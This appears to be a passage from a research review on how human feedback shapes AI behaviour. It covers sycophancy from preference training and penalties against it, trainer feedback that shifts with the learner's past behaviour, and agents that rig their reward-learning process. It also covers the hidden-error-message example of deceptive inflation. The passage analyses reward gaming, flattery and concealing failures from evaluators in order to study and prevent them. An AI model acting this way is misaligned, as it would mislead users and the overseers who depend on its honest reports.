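Telling a model to support the user probably affects not only how much it agrees but also its style, making it warmer and more assertive, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have favoured that style. They did not control for length or sentiment. The prompts also include a user who guesses that the assistant's favourite colour is blue, and agreeing with that guess is hardly a factual error.

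They then tested whether the measured tilt predicts behaviour. They split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to a different model, which was not told to agree or correct. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts tilted towards agreement and fell on the others. Some match was expected, since the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers. But the result still shows that a tilt measured on artificial answers carries over to answers that another model writes on its own.

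A version of that other model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and the experiments did not measure B on human choices, so they support the link from rewards to behaviour much better than the link from raters to rewards.

### Do human raters prefer agreement?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examines which answers human raters prefer. The researchers took 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and had GPT-4 label how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest influences, though not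 always the strongest. Raters also tended to prefer more truthful answers.

No single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. A preference of 56 percent corresponds to a log-odds of 0.24, so the 55 percent row in the table is closer to this evidence than the 73 percent row.

Optimising against a preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues tracked sycophancy while Anthropic trained Claude 2 against its preference model with reinforcement learning. Claude 2 increasingly adjusted its feedback on a text to whether the user liked it, and it more often repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. Best-of-N selection from an earlier model's responses, using the same preference model, made such repeated mistakes less common.

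More recent evidence suggests that raters' preference for answers that agree with the user is small and varies between datasets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an automated grader to score how far answers in three datasets agreed with the user. The grader gave both answers the same score in 40 to 70 percent of comparisons. In the rest, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 59 percent of the time in hh-rlhf and in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers, and 52 percent in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

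These percentages include many cases where the user was right and agreement was the better answer. When users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3 in hh-rlhf, but was slightly below its loss rate in Community Alignment. B refers to prompts with false beliefs, so an average over a whole dataset can be a poor estimate of B.

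Preference training may also add less sycophancy than Shapira and colleagues suggest when they say it "often becomes more pronounced" at this stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy in three families of open models after each stage of training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. After supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model imitates example answers, the models were already about as sycophantic, on average, as their final versions.

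This result does not contradict the covariance theorem, which allows sycophancy to rise or fall. But it is evidence against rater bias being the main source of sycophancy in these models. It also makes the base rate more important, because even a small bias in comparisons can amplify sycophancy that a model already has.

Explicit rules and AI judges can have the same bias as human raters, although Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for replacing human raters with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for well-meaning values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that lead an AI judge to favour sycophantic answers. They then trained a small model using grading rules that either emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 3 percentage points higher with the rules that emphasised them. Because the values were chosen for their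 likely effect, the experiment shows that such values can increase sycophancy during training, but not how often this happens.

### A penalty for agreement

If the problem is a reward gap, a developer can subtract it. Shapira and colleagues replace the reward on prompts with a false belief by

r(x, y) − λ·A(x, y),

which lowers the score of every agreeing answer by λ. Let m₁ be the base model's average of exp(βr) over agreeing answers and m₀ its average over corrections. The penalty they derive is

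λ = (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀),

or zero if this is negative. In the main example m₁/m₀ is exp(β × gap), so λ equals the gap, and the trained model agrees 30 percent of the time, as before. In the example with the absurd answers, λ is zero at β = 0.1 but 0.78 at β = 1. A penalty set for one level of pressure can therefore be wrong for another.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that keep agreement at or below its old rate, this penalty produces the one closest, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, to the policy that training would otherwise have reached. The penalty leaves the base model's own sycophancy untouched, so most of the sycophancy would remain in models like those that Yang and colleagues studied. A larger λ would reduce sycophancy further but would move the policy further from the one that the reward favours.

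A separate λ for every prompt is impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also propose a single value for all prompts with a false belief. The developer still needs a reliable detector of agreement, and agreement can be hard to detect when the model expresses it through selective emphasis or soft endorsement. Training against a faulty detector may teach the model to agree in ways that the detector misses. The formula also requires knowing which users are wrong, because otherwise the penalty would discourage the model from confirming true beliefs.

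Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty in training, but they cite *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) as evidence that the general approach works. Papadatos and Freedman trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity, and subtracted its output from the reward. They asked a model for feedback on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. Best-of-N selection (N up to 32) with the original reward made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion, while selection with the corrected reward made it depend less. They set the size of the penalty by a rule of thumb, not by the formula above, and did not train the model on the corrected reward.

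Mohsin and colleagues used an agreement penalty in reinforcement learning, as one of five reward terms. It penalised answers for hedging and for supporting the opinion the user pressed, even when the evidence favoured that opinion. Other terms rewarded answers for following the evidence. Across five models, the full method reduced sycophancy, by up to 17 points on one kind of SycophancyEval prompt. This shows that such penalties can remain effective during training, but the formula for λ has not been tested.

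Imprecise grading limits how well such penalties work. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a larger penalty on sycophancy made a model's ratings of a text depend much less on whether the user liked it. Some dependence remained, partly because the grader sometimes gave the more sycophantic of two answers the lower sycophancy score, an error that a larger penalty cannot correct.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, address a case where sycophancy comes from the overall pattern of the preference data rather than any single comparison. They penalised the model for relying on its internal representation of sycophancy when preferring one answer to another. This reduced sycophancy without changing the preference data, while methods that altered only the data or the loss failed.

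### Does it matter who rates the answers?

Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why raters might prefer agreement. Raters may like an answer that seems supportive of the user, even when they don't share the user's belief. They may also share the belief and prefer an answer that agrees with it. The second explanation leads to the conjecture that models trained on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts will be more sycophantic than models trained on ratings from independent raters.

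Suppose that people who hold a false belief choose the agreeing answer 80 percent of the time, and that everyone else chooses it 40 percent of the time. When users who state the belief rate the answers themselves, the log-odds of choosing agreement are 1.39. Independent raters, if only 30 percent of them share the belief, choose agreement 52 percent of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.08. If the model initially agrees 30 percent of the time, training at β = 2 raises this to 87 percent with the users' ratings and 33 percent with the independent ones. The advantage of independent raters disappears if nearly everyone holds the belief, and raters who like supportive answers would still favour agreement.

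Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, and the existing evidence is indirect. Sharma and colleagues showed answers to other people's misconceptions to crowd workers who had no fact-checking tools. The workers usually preferred a helpful correction to a persuasive sycophantic answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Independent raters can therefore still prefer sycophantic answers, although the experiment did not compare them with users rating answers to their own prompts.

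The datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied differ in who rates the answers. Chatbot Arena users vote on answers to their own questions, while hh-rlhf raters, according to the researchers, judged answers as if they had written the requests. The tilt on invalid moral and interpersonal claims was much larger in Chatbot Arena, which fits the conjecture, but the tilt over all prompts was about the same in both datasets. The datasets also contain different questions, answers and instructions, any of which could explain the larger tilt in Chatbot Arena.

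## How does feedback change with the learner's own behaviour?

The results so far assume that an action earns the same average feedback whatever the agent did before. This assumption fails in animal training. Trainers deliberately praise a badly behaved dog for a small improvement, then withhold that praise once the dog does better. Their feedback is endogenous because it depends on the dog's past behaviour, even though the dog isn't trying to influence them. This dependence is harmless if it raises or lowers the feedback on all actions together and the agent allows for it, but it can do lasting harm if it changes which action scores highest.

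### The virtual dog

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people treat artificial agents in the same way. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square on a grid as fast as possible without crossing green squares. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest route that avoided them. Participants saw examples of all three before they began.

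After every step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats, and "Do Nothing" at zero. The researchers had scripted the dog's three walks, so the feedback did not affect its route. In the first two walks the dog was bad, alright or good, depending on the participant's group. In the third it was alright for everyone, so the first step of that walk was the same in all groups and only the dog's past behaviour differed.

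| Behaviour in the first two walks | Mean feedback on the step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise a step when it followed bad behaviour and to criticise the same step otherwise. The difference between the group that saw the step after bad behaviour and each of the other groups was statistically clear. The evidence that this group's feedback was positive at all is weaker, since it only just passed a one-sided test. The group's mean is also far below its median, so some participants must have criticised the dog strongly. MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how many people took part.

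Earlier studies found that people give less feedback as training goes on, as Cobot's users did, but boredom could explain that decline. Boredom cannot easily explain these results, because all participants had watched two walks before the step in question, and a bored trainer would give weaker feedback, not feedback of the opposite sign.

### Feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people compare an action with what the agent usually does. Reinforcement learning already has a quantity for this, the advantage:

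A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s).

Here Q^π(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy π, and V^π(s) is the return it can expect if it follows π from state s onward. Suppose three actions have returns of 0, 6 and 10, and the episode then ends. The table shows the feedback each action gets from a trainer who reports the action's advantage.

| The agent usually picks | Action worth 0 | Action worth 6 | Action worth 10 |
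|---|---|---|---|
| the worst action | 0 | +6 | +10 |
| the middle action | −6 | 0 | +4 |
| the best action | −10 | −4 | 0 |

The middle action earns +6 from a trainer watching the worst policy and −4 from one watching the best. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, animal trainers learn to give feedback in this pattern, with more praise for bigger improvements and less praise as the animal adopts the right behaviour. Within each row the actions keep their order, and the best action is always 4 points ahead of the middle one, so the feedback ranks the actions correctly at any given moment.

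The level of the feedback, however, does not measure how well the agent is doing. V is the average of Q over the agent's own choices, so the average advantage of those choices is always zero. An agent that always picks the worst action and one that always picks the best both earn 0 per round, so a designer could not tell them apart from the total alone.

The advantage formula only partly fits the dog experiment. It correctly predicts praise after bad behaviour and criticism after good behaviour. But a dog that had been alright all along did nothing unusual in the third walk, so its step should have earned about zero. Instead, it received the lowest average feedback of all. Perhaps participants were annoyed that the dog had ignored their feedback twice, or were also comparing its behaviour with the shortest route, which they had been asked to teach. The experiment is good evidence that feedback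 depends on earlier behaviour, but weaker evidence for this formula.

### Learning from a moving standard

If feedback is an advantage, an agent can use it directly. Many reinforcement learning algorithms have one component that chooses actions and another, the critic, that estimates their advantages from rewards. MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), puts the trainer in the critic's place. After each piece of feedback f, it changes the policy's parameters θ by

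Δθ = α · ∇π(s, a) · f / π(s, a).

Moving the parameters along the gradient ∇π(s, a) makes the action more likely, and α sets the step size. So positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves the parameters unchanged. Dividing by the action's current probability, π(s, a), compensates for rare actions getting feedback less often.

This rule still works when the trainer's standard moves. Probabilities must add up to 1, so an agent cannot make every action more likely at once, and adding the same amount to the feedback on every action has no effect on average. When feedback equals the advantage, the algorithm converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. In the three-action example, a trainer who misjudges how the agent usually behaves will use the wrong V, but the error is the same for every action, so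 it also cancels out.

Knox and Stone's earlier algorithm, TAMER, is based on the assumption that the trainer's standard is fixed. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that TAMER treats feedback as the value of an action under an ideal policy the trainer is assumed to have in mind. It fits a model to all the feedback collected so far and picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. Because it does not add up future rewards, it avoids the problem of robots that wander forever to collect encouragement.

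Treating the trainer's standard as fixed causes trouble when the agent pools judgements made at different times. Suppose an agent that usually picks the worst of three actions tries the other two once each, and records +6 for the middle action and +10 for the best. It switches to the best action. The trainer soon expects this and gives 0, so the action's average falls to 5. That is below the middle action's 6, so an agent that compares averages switches back to the middle action, whereas COACH would have left the policy unchanged.

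MacGlashan and colleagues produced a similar failure on a real robot. They wanted it to stay put whenever it saw a ball and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. Using TAMER, they first taught it to stay by giving many rewards in quick succession, which added up to a large total, and then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed. They rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward. The single reward was much less than TAMER's model had predicted for staying, so it lowered that prediction until it was below the one for driving forward.

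This demonstration was designed to expose the fault. In the wider robot tests, COACH learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned the three simple ones and failed at the two that combined several skills. The trainer was one of the researchers and used the techniques that COACH was designed for, so the comparison doesn't show how either method would perform with ordinary users. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to deep neural networks.

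In a simulation by MacGlashan and colleagues, how well each algorithm did depended on the kind of feedback. They ran Q-learning (a standard reward-maximising algorithm), COACH and a simplified version of TAMER 99 times each on a small grid with several kinds of artificial feedback. When the feedback was the advantage (how much better an action was than the learner's current behaviour), COACH did best. TAMER failed to improve in 29 percent of runs, and Q-learning was still doing badly after 100 episodes in 14 percent. When each action had a fixed score, TAMER did slightly better than COACH, while Q-learning tended to avoid finishing because continuing brought more praise. When rewards were given only at the goal and on forbidden squares, Q-learning did well, and COACH did badly until the researchers let feedback affect earlier decisions.

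Each algorithm thus works best with the kind of feedback it was designed for, but trainers give different kinds. Zhang and colleagues describe studies in which some trainers mostly rewarded correct actions, others mostly punished mistakes, and some hardly reacted. Experimenters could also change what a trainer's silence meant by changing the instructions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent might infer its trainer's style during training, since any fixed interpretation of feedback will be wrong for some trainers.

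### Praise as teaching

In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) suggest why people give feedback that a reward-maximising agent handles badly. They argue that praise usually communicates what the teacher knows about the value of an action. For example, a toddler struggling to open a box keeps trying after her mother smiles encouragingly and leaves the room. She would have less reason to continue if the smile were only a reward, like food, but if she learned from it that she was on the right track, she would still have that information.

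Part of their evidence comes from their own 2015 experiment, in which people trained a virtual dog to follow a path to a goal. Nearly everyone rewarded the dog for steps along the path as well as for reaching the end. Some dogs ran a standard reward-maximising algorithm and learned to walk back and repeat a stretch of the path. A trainer who thought of praise as an incentive would have stopped giving it, or punished the backward steps enough that the loop brought no net reward. Participants instead kept rewarding the forward steps, which the dogs could exploit.

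This fits the view that people use praise to teach, but it doesn't show that they report advantages. A trainer with a fixed idea of which steps are good would also have praised every forward step. The trainers might also have failed to notice the loop, or not known how to stop it. The explanation makes little practical difference to an agent's designer, because the trainers did not adapt their feedback to a learner that maximised it.

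### Evaluators who favour what the agent already does

Teachers who report advantages rate the same action lower as the agent improves. Other evaluators may rate it higher over time, because they get used to what the agent does or because confirmation bias makes them favour answers like those they have already accepted. Ghasemi and Crowley's sycophantic evaluators behave like this, and their bonus can make them rate a worse action above a better one once the agent picks it often enough. The following hypothetical example shows how large the bonus must be for the agent to get stuck on the worse action.

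Let action A be worth 1 and action B be worth 0, and let evaluators add a bonus of k times the probability that the agent picks the action. If the agent picks B with probability q, the average scores are

A: 1 + k(1 − q)
B: kq.

B scores higher when kq > 1 + k − kq, which means

q > (1 + k) / (2k).

With k = 2, the threshold is 3/4.

| Share of choices that go to B | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
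| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 70% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 1 | 2 |

An agent that shifts gradually towards the higher-scoring action ends up at A if it starts by choosing B 70 percent of the time, and at B if it starts at 80 percent. The second agent gets stuck because each shift towards B raises B's score further. It then loses 1 in latent reward every round, as in Proposition 1, but only because of where it started. An agent that started by choosing at random would have ended up at A.

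Lock-in is impossible if k is at most 1, because the threshold is then at least 100 percent and B can never score higher than A. At k = 1, the scores are equal if the agent always picks B, but A scores higher if the agent picks A even occasionally. In general, lock-in requires the bonus factor to exceed the true difference between the actions. As k grows, the agent can pick B less often and still lock in. The threshold is 62.5 percent at k = 4 and approaches 50 percent for larger k.

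Enough regular exploration can prevent lock-in. With k = 2, an agent that has to pick A more than a quarter of the time never reaches the threshold. Trying A occasionally is not enough, because an agent that otherwise always picks B sees a score of 1 for A and 2 for B. A would score 3 if the agent picked it habitually, but the agent cannot learn this from isolated trials. It would have to anticipate its effect on the evaluators, and that ability can also let an agent gain by changing them.

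Feedback with a habit bonus differs from a teacher's feedback in the gap between the two actions' scores. A trainer who reports advantages gives A a score of q and B a score of −(1 − q), so A leads by 1 whatever the agent does. With the habit bonus, A's lead is 1 + k(1 − 2q), which shrinks as B becomes more common and can turn negative. COACH is unaffected by a shift that all actions share, but it cannot correct for a change in the gap.

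### Raters who follow earlier ratings

An agent can also affect its feedback by creating a record that later evaluators see. When a website recommends an item, the resulting rating becomes part of the item's history and may sway the next user. *Bandit Learning with Biased Human Feedback* (Tang and Ho, 2019) cites an experiment in which forum posts were more likely to receive upvotes if the researchers had added one at the start. The paper examines whether a bandit algorithm can still find the best item when users follow earlier ratings in this way.

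In one model, each item has a quality θ, the probability that a user has a good experience with it. The algorithm receives only positive or negative ratings from users. Its regret is called latent because it counts the good experiences that users miss, which the algorithm doesn't observe. How the algorithm's behaviour changes the feedback depends on how users weigh the ratings they see.

Suppose first that they respond only to ρ, the share of earlier ratings that are positive, however many ratings there are. For instance, the chance of a positive rating might be

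0.5θ + 0.5ρ.

If an item of quality 0.6 has a lucky start and its average reaches 0.9, the next rating is positive with probability 0.75. This is below 0.9, so new ratings tend to lower the average until it reaches 0.6, where the formula also gives 0.6. Herding only delays the right answer in this example. With other formulas the average may settle at a wrong value, but an algorithm that knows the formula can calculate the quality from that value.

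Tang and Ho prove that such an algorithm achieves sublinear regret if a one-point rise in the average rating always raises the chance of a positive rating by less than one point. Stronger herding slows learning. If users gave earlier ratings a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the bound on regret for a fixed set of items would grow with the 2.5th power of the logarithm of the number of rounds, instead of with the logarithm itself. The algorithm requires information about how users respond to earlier ratings. Tang and Ho suggest that a platform could get this from market research or experiments, and they report that small errors in it do little harm.

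Now suppose that users take the number of ratings into account as well. They treat each of the n earlier ratings as one piece of evidence and their own experience as m pieces, so that the chance of a positive rating is

(mθ + nρ) / (m + n).

A thousand ratings are better evidence than ten if they are independent, but these are not, because each user has already copied from earlier users. Tang and Ho prove that the average rating still converges, but to a random value, which follows a beta distribution with parameters mθ and m(1 − θ), where θ is the quality. With m = 2 and θ = 0.5, every final average between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

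If two items have quality 0.6 and 0.4 and m is 5, the worse item would end up with the higher average rating about 24 percent of the time, even if the algorithm showed both to an unlimited number of users. No algorithm can achieve sublinear regret in this model, even if it knows the formula.

The two models differ in how much a new rating depends on the user's own experience. In the first model, that share stays fixed, at one half in the example, so every rating adds a similar amount of information and the total grows without limit. In the second, the share after n ratings is m/(m + n). With m = 5, it is a half after five ratings, 5 percent after 95 and half a percent after 995. The information in a rating is roughly proportional to the square of this share, so the total stays below a fixed limit however many ratings arrive. Most of what an algorithm can ever learn about an item therefore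 comes from its first few users, and the algorithm cannot repeat that early stage with new users.

A platform can, however, hide earlier ratings from some users. Tang and Ho describe a simple procedure that hides them from an initial group, then shows everyone else the item the algorithm chose most often in that stage, along with its rating history. This restores sublinear regret even if the initial group is a vanishing share of the total, such as 1,000 users out of a million. The result depends on the assumption that users who see no ratings report their experience without bias.

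Tang and Ho also apply the model to police patrols, where hiding the history could be harder. Officers who know an area has a record of crime may stop more people there and so report more crime, which strengthens the record. If the officers' reports follow the second model, the police cannot work out the true crime rates from them and may keep sending patrols to the wrong areas.

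## When does an agent gain by steering its evaluators?

An agent that plans ahead can treat its evaluators as part of the world that its actions change. It may then get more reward by changing the standard it has to meet, the evaluators' beliefs about what it did, or their preferences than by doing better work. Whether the agent gains from this depends on how its objective accounts for the agent's own influence.

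### The household robot

Suppose a household robot has a switch that its owner uses to pick the evening's job. If the robot leaves the switch alone, the owner will choose tidying with probability 0.8 and cooking with probability 0.2. A tidy house scores 5 by the tidying standard, a good meal scores 8 by the cooking standard, and each job scores 0 by the other standard. The designers have told the robot to score well by whichever standard the switch shows.

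If the robot waits for the owner to set the switch, its expected score is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.6. If the robot sets the switch to cooking, it gets 8. But four times in five the owner would have wanted a tidy house, so by the standard the owner would have chosen, this is worth 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 on average. Setting the switch therefore raises the robot's expected score by 2.4 and lowers its expected value to the owner by 4.

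Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse agents that learn their reward function while already acting on it. A history h is the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations. A learning process ρ assigns each candidate reward function R a probability that depends on the history, and the agent maximises the expected value of

Σ P(R | h, ρ) · R(h), summed over all candidates R.

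The history appears twice in this formula, so the agent can raise the total either by scoring well on a given reward function or by producing a history that makes an easier reward function more probable.

A learning process is unriggable if the agent's policy cannot change the expected reward function, which is the average of the candidate reward functions weighted by their final probabilities. Otherwise it is riggable. The robot's process is riggable because the expected reward function puts weight 0.8 on tidying and 0.2 on cooking if the robot waits, but all its weight on cooking if the robot sets the switch. A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment alone determine the correct reward function, so the agent's actions can reveal it but not change it.

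Armstrong and colleagues illustrate these definitions with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. Banking scores 10 by the banker's standard, and medicine scores 1 by the doctor's.

- If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a settled fact, and the process is uninfluenceable.
- If the mother always recommends banking and the father medicine, the child chooses the standard by choosing whom to ask, and the process is riggable.
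- If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the expected reward function is half banker and half doctor whomever the child asks. The process is unriggable, but the child can still influence it, because the choice of parent decides the outcome whenever the two would disagree.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still reward bad behaviour. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally earns 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards and earn 1 if the other side wins. White's victory is the goal half the time either way, so the expected reward function does not change. But the agent gains by swapping, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

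Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, and therefore the same optimal behaviour. The set of all deterministic environments is always large enough.

The equivalence holds only for expected values, and the matching reward functions can be strange. In the coin-toss version of the career example, if both parents would say "banker", the matching reward function is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. The chess process also has an uninfluenceable counterpart, under which the agent still swaps the rewards and loses on purpose. A designer therefore has to check both that the agent cannot change the reward and that the right facts determine it.

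### What riggable learning costs

An agent with a riggable process may accept a loss by every standard it is considering. Suppose that setting the switch breaks a dish, which lowers the robot's score by 1 under both the tidying and the cooking standard. The robot still sets the switch, because 8 − 1 = 7 is more than 5.6. Cooking without touching the switch would have been better by both standards, but the robot would then probably have been judged by the tidying standard and scored nothing for the meal.

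In a simulation of the career example, Armstrong and colleagues put money worth 10 and a stethoscope worth 1 on a small grid, where each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. An agent that asked neither parent weighted the two standards equally. The researchers compared an ordinary agent with a counterfactual one, whose goal was whatever the mother would have said if the agent had gone straight to her. They treated the mother's answer as the correct standard for both agents.

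| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent learned to do | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin tosses | Ask the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent walks to the mother to ask a question whose answer it can already predict, because the banker's standard takes effect only once the agent hears her answer. In the second row, it can predict that the answer would be unfavorable, so it never asks. It then assigns itself a reward of 4.9 for the money, which is half the banker's reward minus the penalty for one step.

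The same repair works for the household robot. If its goal is to satisfy the standard the owner would have chosen if the robot had left the switch alone, then setting the switch to cooking is worth 1.6, tidying immediately is worth 4 and waiting is worth 5.6, so the robot waits.

A counterfactual goal also excludes influence that the owner might welcome. If the robot mentions that guests are coming, the owner may have good reason to switch from tidying to cooking, but the robot's goal is still what the owner would have chosen without hearing about them. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty. A process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want to rule out rigging must decide much of the process in advance.

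### Acting only on the current estimate

One objection is that the robot misbehaves only if it has an unusual objective, one that gives it credit now for meeting a standard it will bring about later. An agent that judges every plan by its current estimate of the reward function gains nothing by changing the estimate. With 0.8 on tidying and 0.2 on cooking, tidying is worth 4 and cooking 1.6 wherever the switch ends up, so the robot tidies and leaves the switch alone. Learning from human feedback is similar while the reward model stays fixed, because the algorithm then gives the agent no credit for changing later versions of the model.

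The objection is right that an agent has no direct incentive to steer its evaluators if it ignores how its estimate will change. But such an agent also sees no value in finding out what the owner wants, so the robot now scores 4 instead of the 5.6 it would have scored by waiting.

An agent may also change people as a means to something else. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. The person in the example, also called Derek, has the ambition to be a poet above all else but does not pursue it. An assistant that judges everything by this initial ambition will encourage him to write. Once he becomes a poet, he hates the life and rates it −10 per step by his new standard, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still uses his old one.

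Updating the estimate at every step does not solve the problem either. In another of their examples, a recommender system picks whatever the user currently values most, which is clickbait. Each choice is best by the user's current standard, but the clickbait erodes the user's trust and lowers later rewards. The system does not choose clickbait in order to change the user, and it would avoid this harm if it planned further ahead.

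### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An agent can gain by influencing what an evaluator believes the agent did, even if the evaluator's standard never changes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. They judged the hand from video, and sometimes gave positive feedback when it was merely in front of the ball.

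*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives a theory of such errors. The agent sees the full state of the world, while the evaluator sees only observations, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. The evaluator then compares logs by the Bradley-Terry formula, using the return the evaluator expects under that belief. If each sequence of events always produces the same observations, a standard reward model with unlimited data learns this apparent return, up to a constant, and the agent maximises it.

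For any sequence of events, the overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is likewise the amount by which the apparent return falls short of the true return. Lang and colleagues define two faults by comparing a policy with a reference policy.

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent return.
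- Overjustification: the policy has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower true return.

An agent that overjustifies gives the evaluator a more accurate picture but sacrifices too much to do so. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

Their main theorem compares a policy that maximises only the apparent return with one that maximises only the true return. Relative to the second policy, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The evaluator's beliefs can be any probability distribution over events, however unreasonable, as long as they depend only on the observations and not on the agent's actual policy.

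The proof is short. Averaged over a policy's behaviour,

apparent return = true return + overestimation − underestimation.

Moving from the policy with the highest true return to the one that looks best raises the apparent return and lowers the true return. The apparent return exceeds the true return by overestimation minus underestimation, so overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall. It is called deceptive inflation when overestimation and the apparent return both rise, and overjustification when underestimation and the true return both fall.

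The theorem classifies failures but does not predict how often they occur, because it assumes that the policy that looks best is not actually the best. The term "deceptive" does not imply that the agent intends to mislead anyone.

### A hidden error message

In an example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs software. Installing a graphics driver earns a reward of 1. The agent can then stop or try to install a second package, which adds 10 if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. It can also suppress error messages during the second installation, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. Suppose a hidden failure subtracts 6 because the evaluator dislikes concealment.

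The evaluator reads only the log. If the log mentions the driver but not the package, the evaluator believes with probability h that the agent hid a failure, and otherwise that it stopped after the driver. Such a log therefore has an apparent return of 1 − 6h. The table gives the average returns for two chances of success and two values of h.

| Policy after installing the driver | True return, 50% chance of success | Apparent, h = 0.5 | Apparent, h = 0.9 | True return, 10% chance of success | Apparent, h = 0.9 |
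|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With an even chance of success, the agent should install the package and log any errors. An evaluator with a suspicion of 0.5 scores hiding errors higher than logging them (4.5 versus 3.5), so training produces deceptive inflation. If the suspicion is above 5/6, honest logging scores highest.

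With a 10 percent chance of success, the agent should stop. At a suspicion of 0.9, it instead attempts an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure looks better than a log that might conceal one. This is overjustification, and it lowers the true return by 3.5. Lowering the suspicion doesn't help, because below 5/6 the agent hides errors again. Hiding errors always looks better than stopping, because stopping always produces the ambiguous log, while an agent that attempts the installation and hides errors sometimes succeeds.

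An evaluator who knew the agent's policy could avoid these mistakes. If the agent always attempted the installation and hid its failures, a log that didn't mention the package would always mean the installation had failed. With h at 1, hiding would score exactly its true return. Lang and colleagues prove that apparent and true returns agree when the evaluator knows the policy and reasons perfectly, though they consider such an evaluator unrealistic.

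Lang and colleagues tested the calculations with a simulated evaluator, and the agent switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicts. This confirms only the derivation, because the simulated evaluator followed the assumed choice rule. They also cite experiments in which language models misled evaluators who had limited time.

### Can modelling the evaluator's beliefs recover the true return?

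The problem arises partly because the reward model attributes the evaluator's feedback to what the agent did rather than to what the evaluator believes it did. A learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs could correct this. In the robot-hand case, it would learn from the mistaken praise that people value a grasped ball, and could then reward actual grasping.

Lang and colleagues show the limits of this correction. Changing the true return of some events leaves the feedback exactly the same if, for every observation, the changes average to zero under the evaluator's belief. They define the ambiguity as the set of all such changes that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. Feedback determines the true return, up to a constant, only if this set contains only the zero change.

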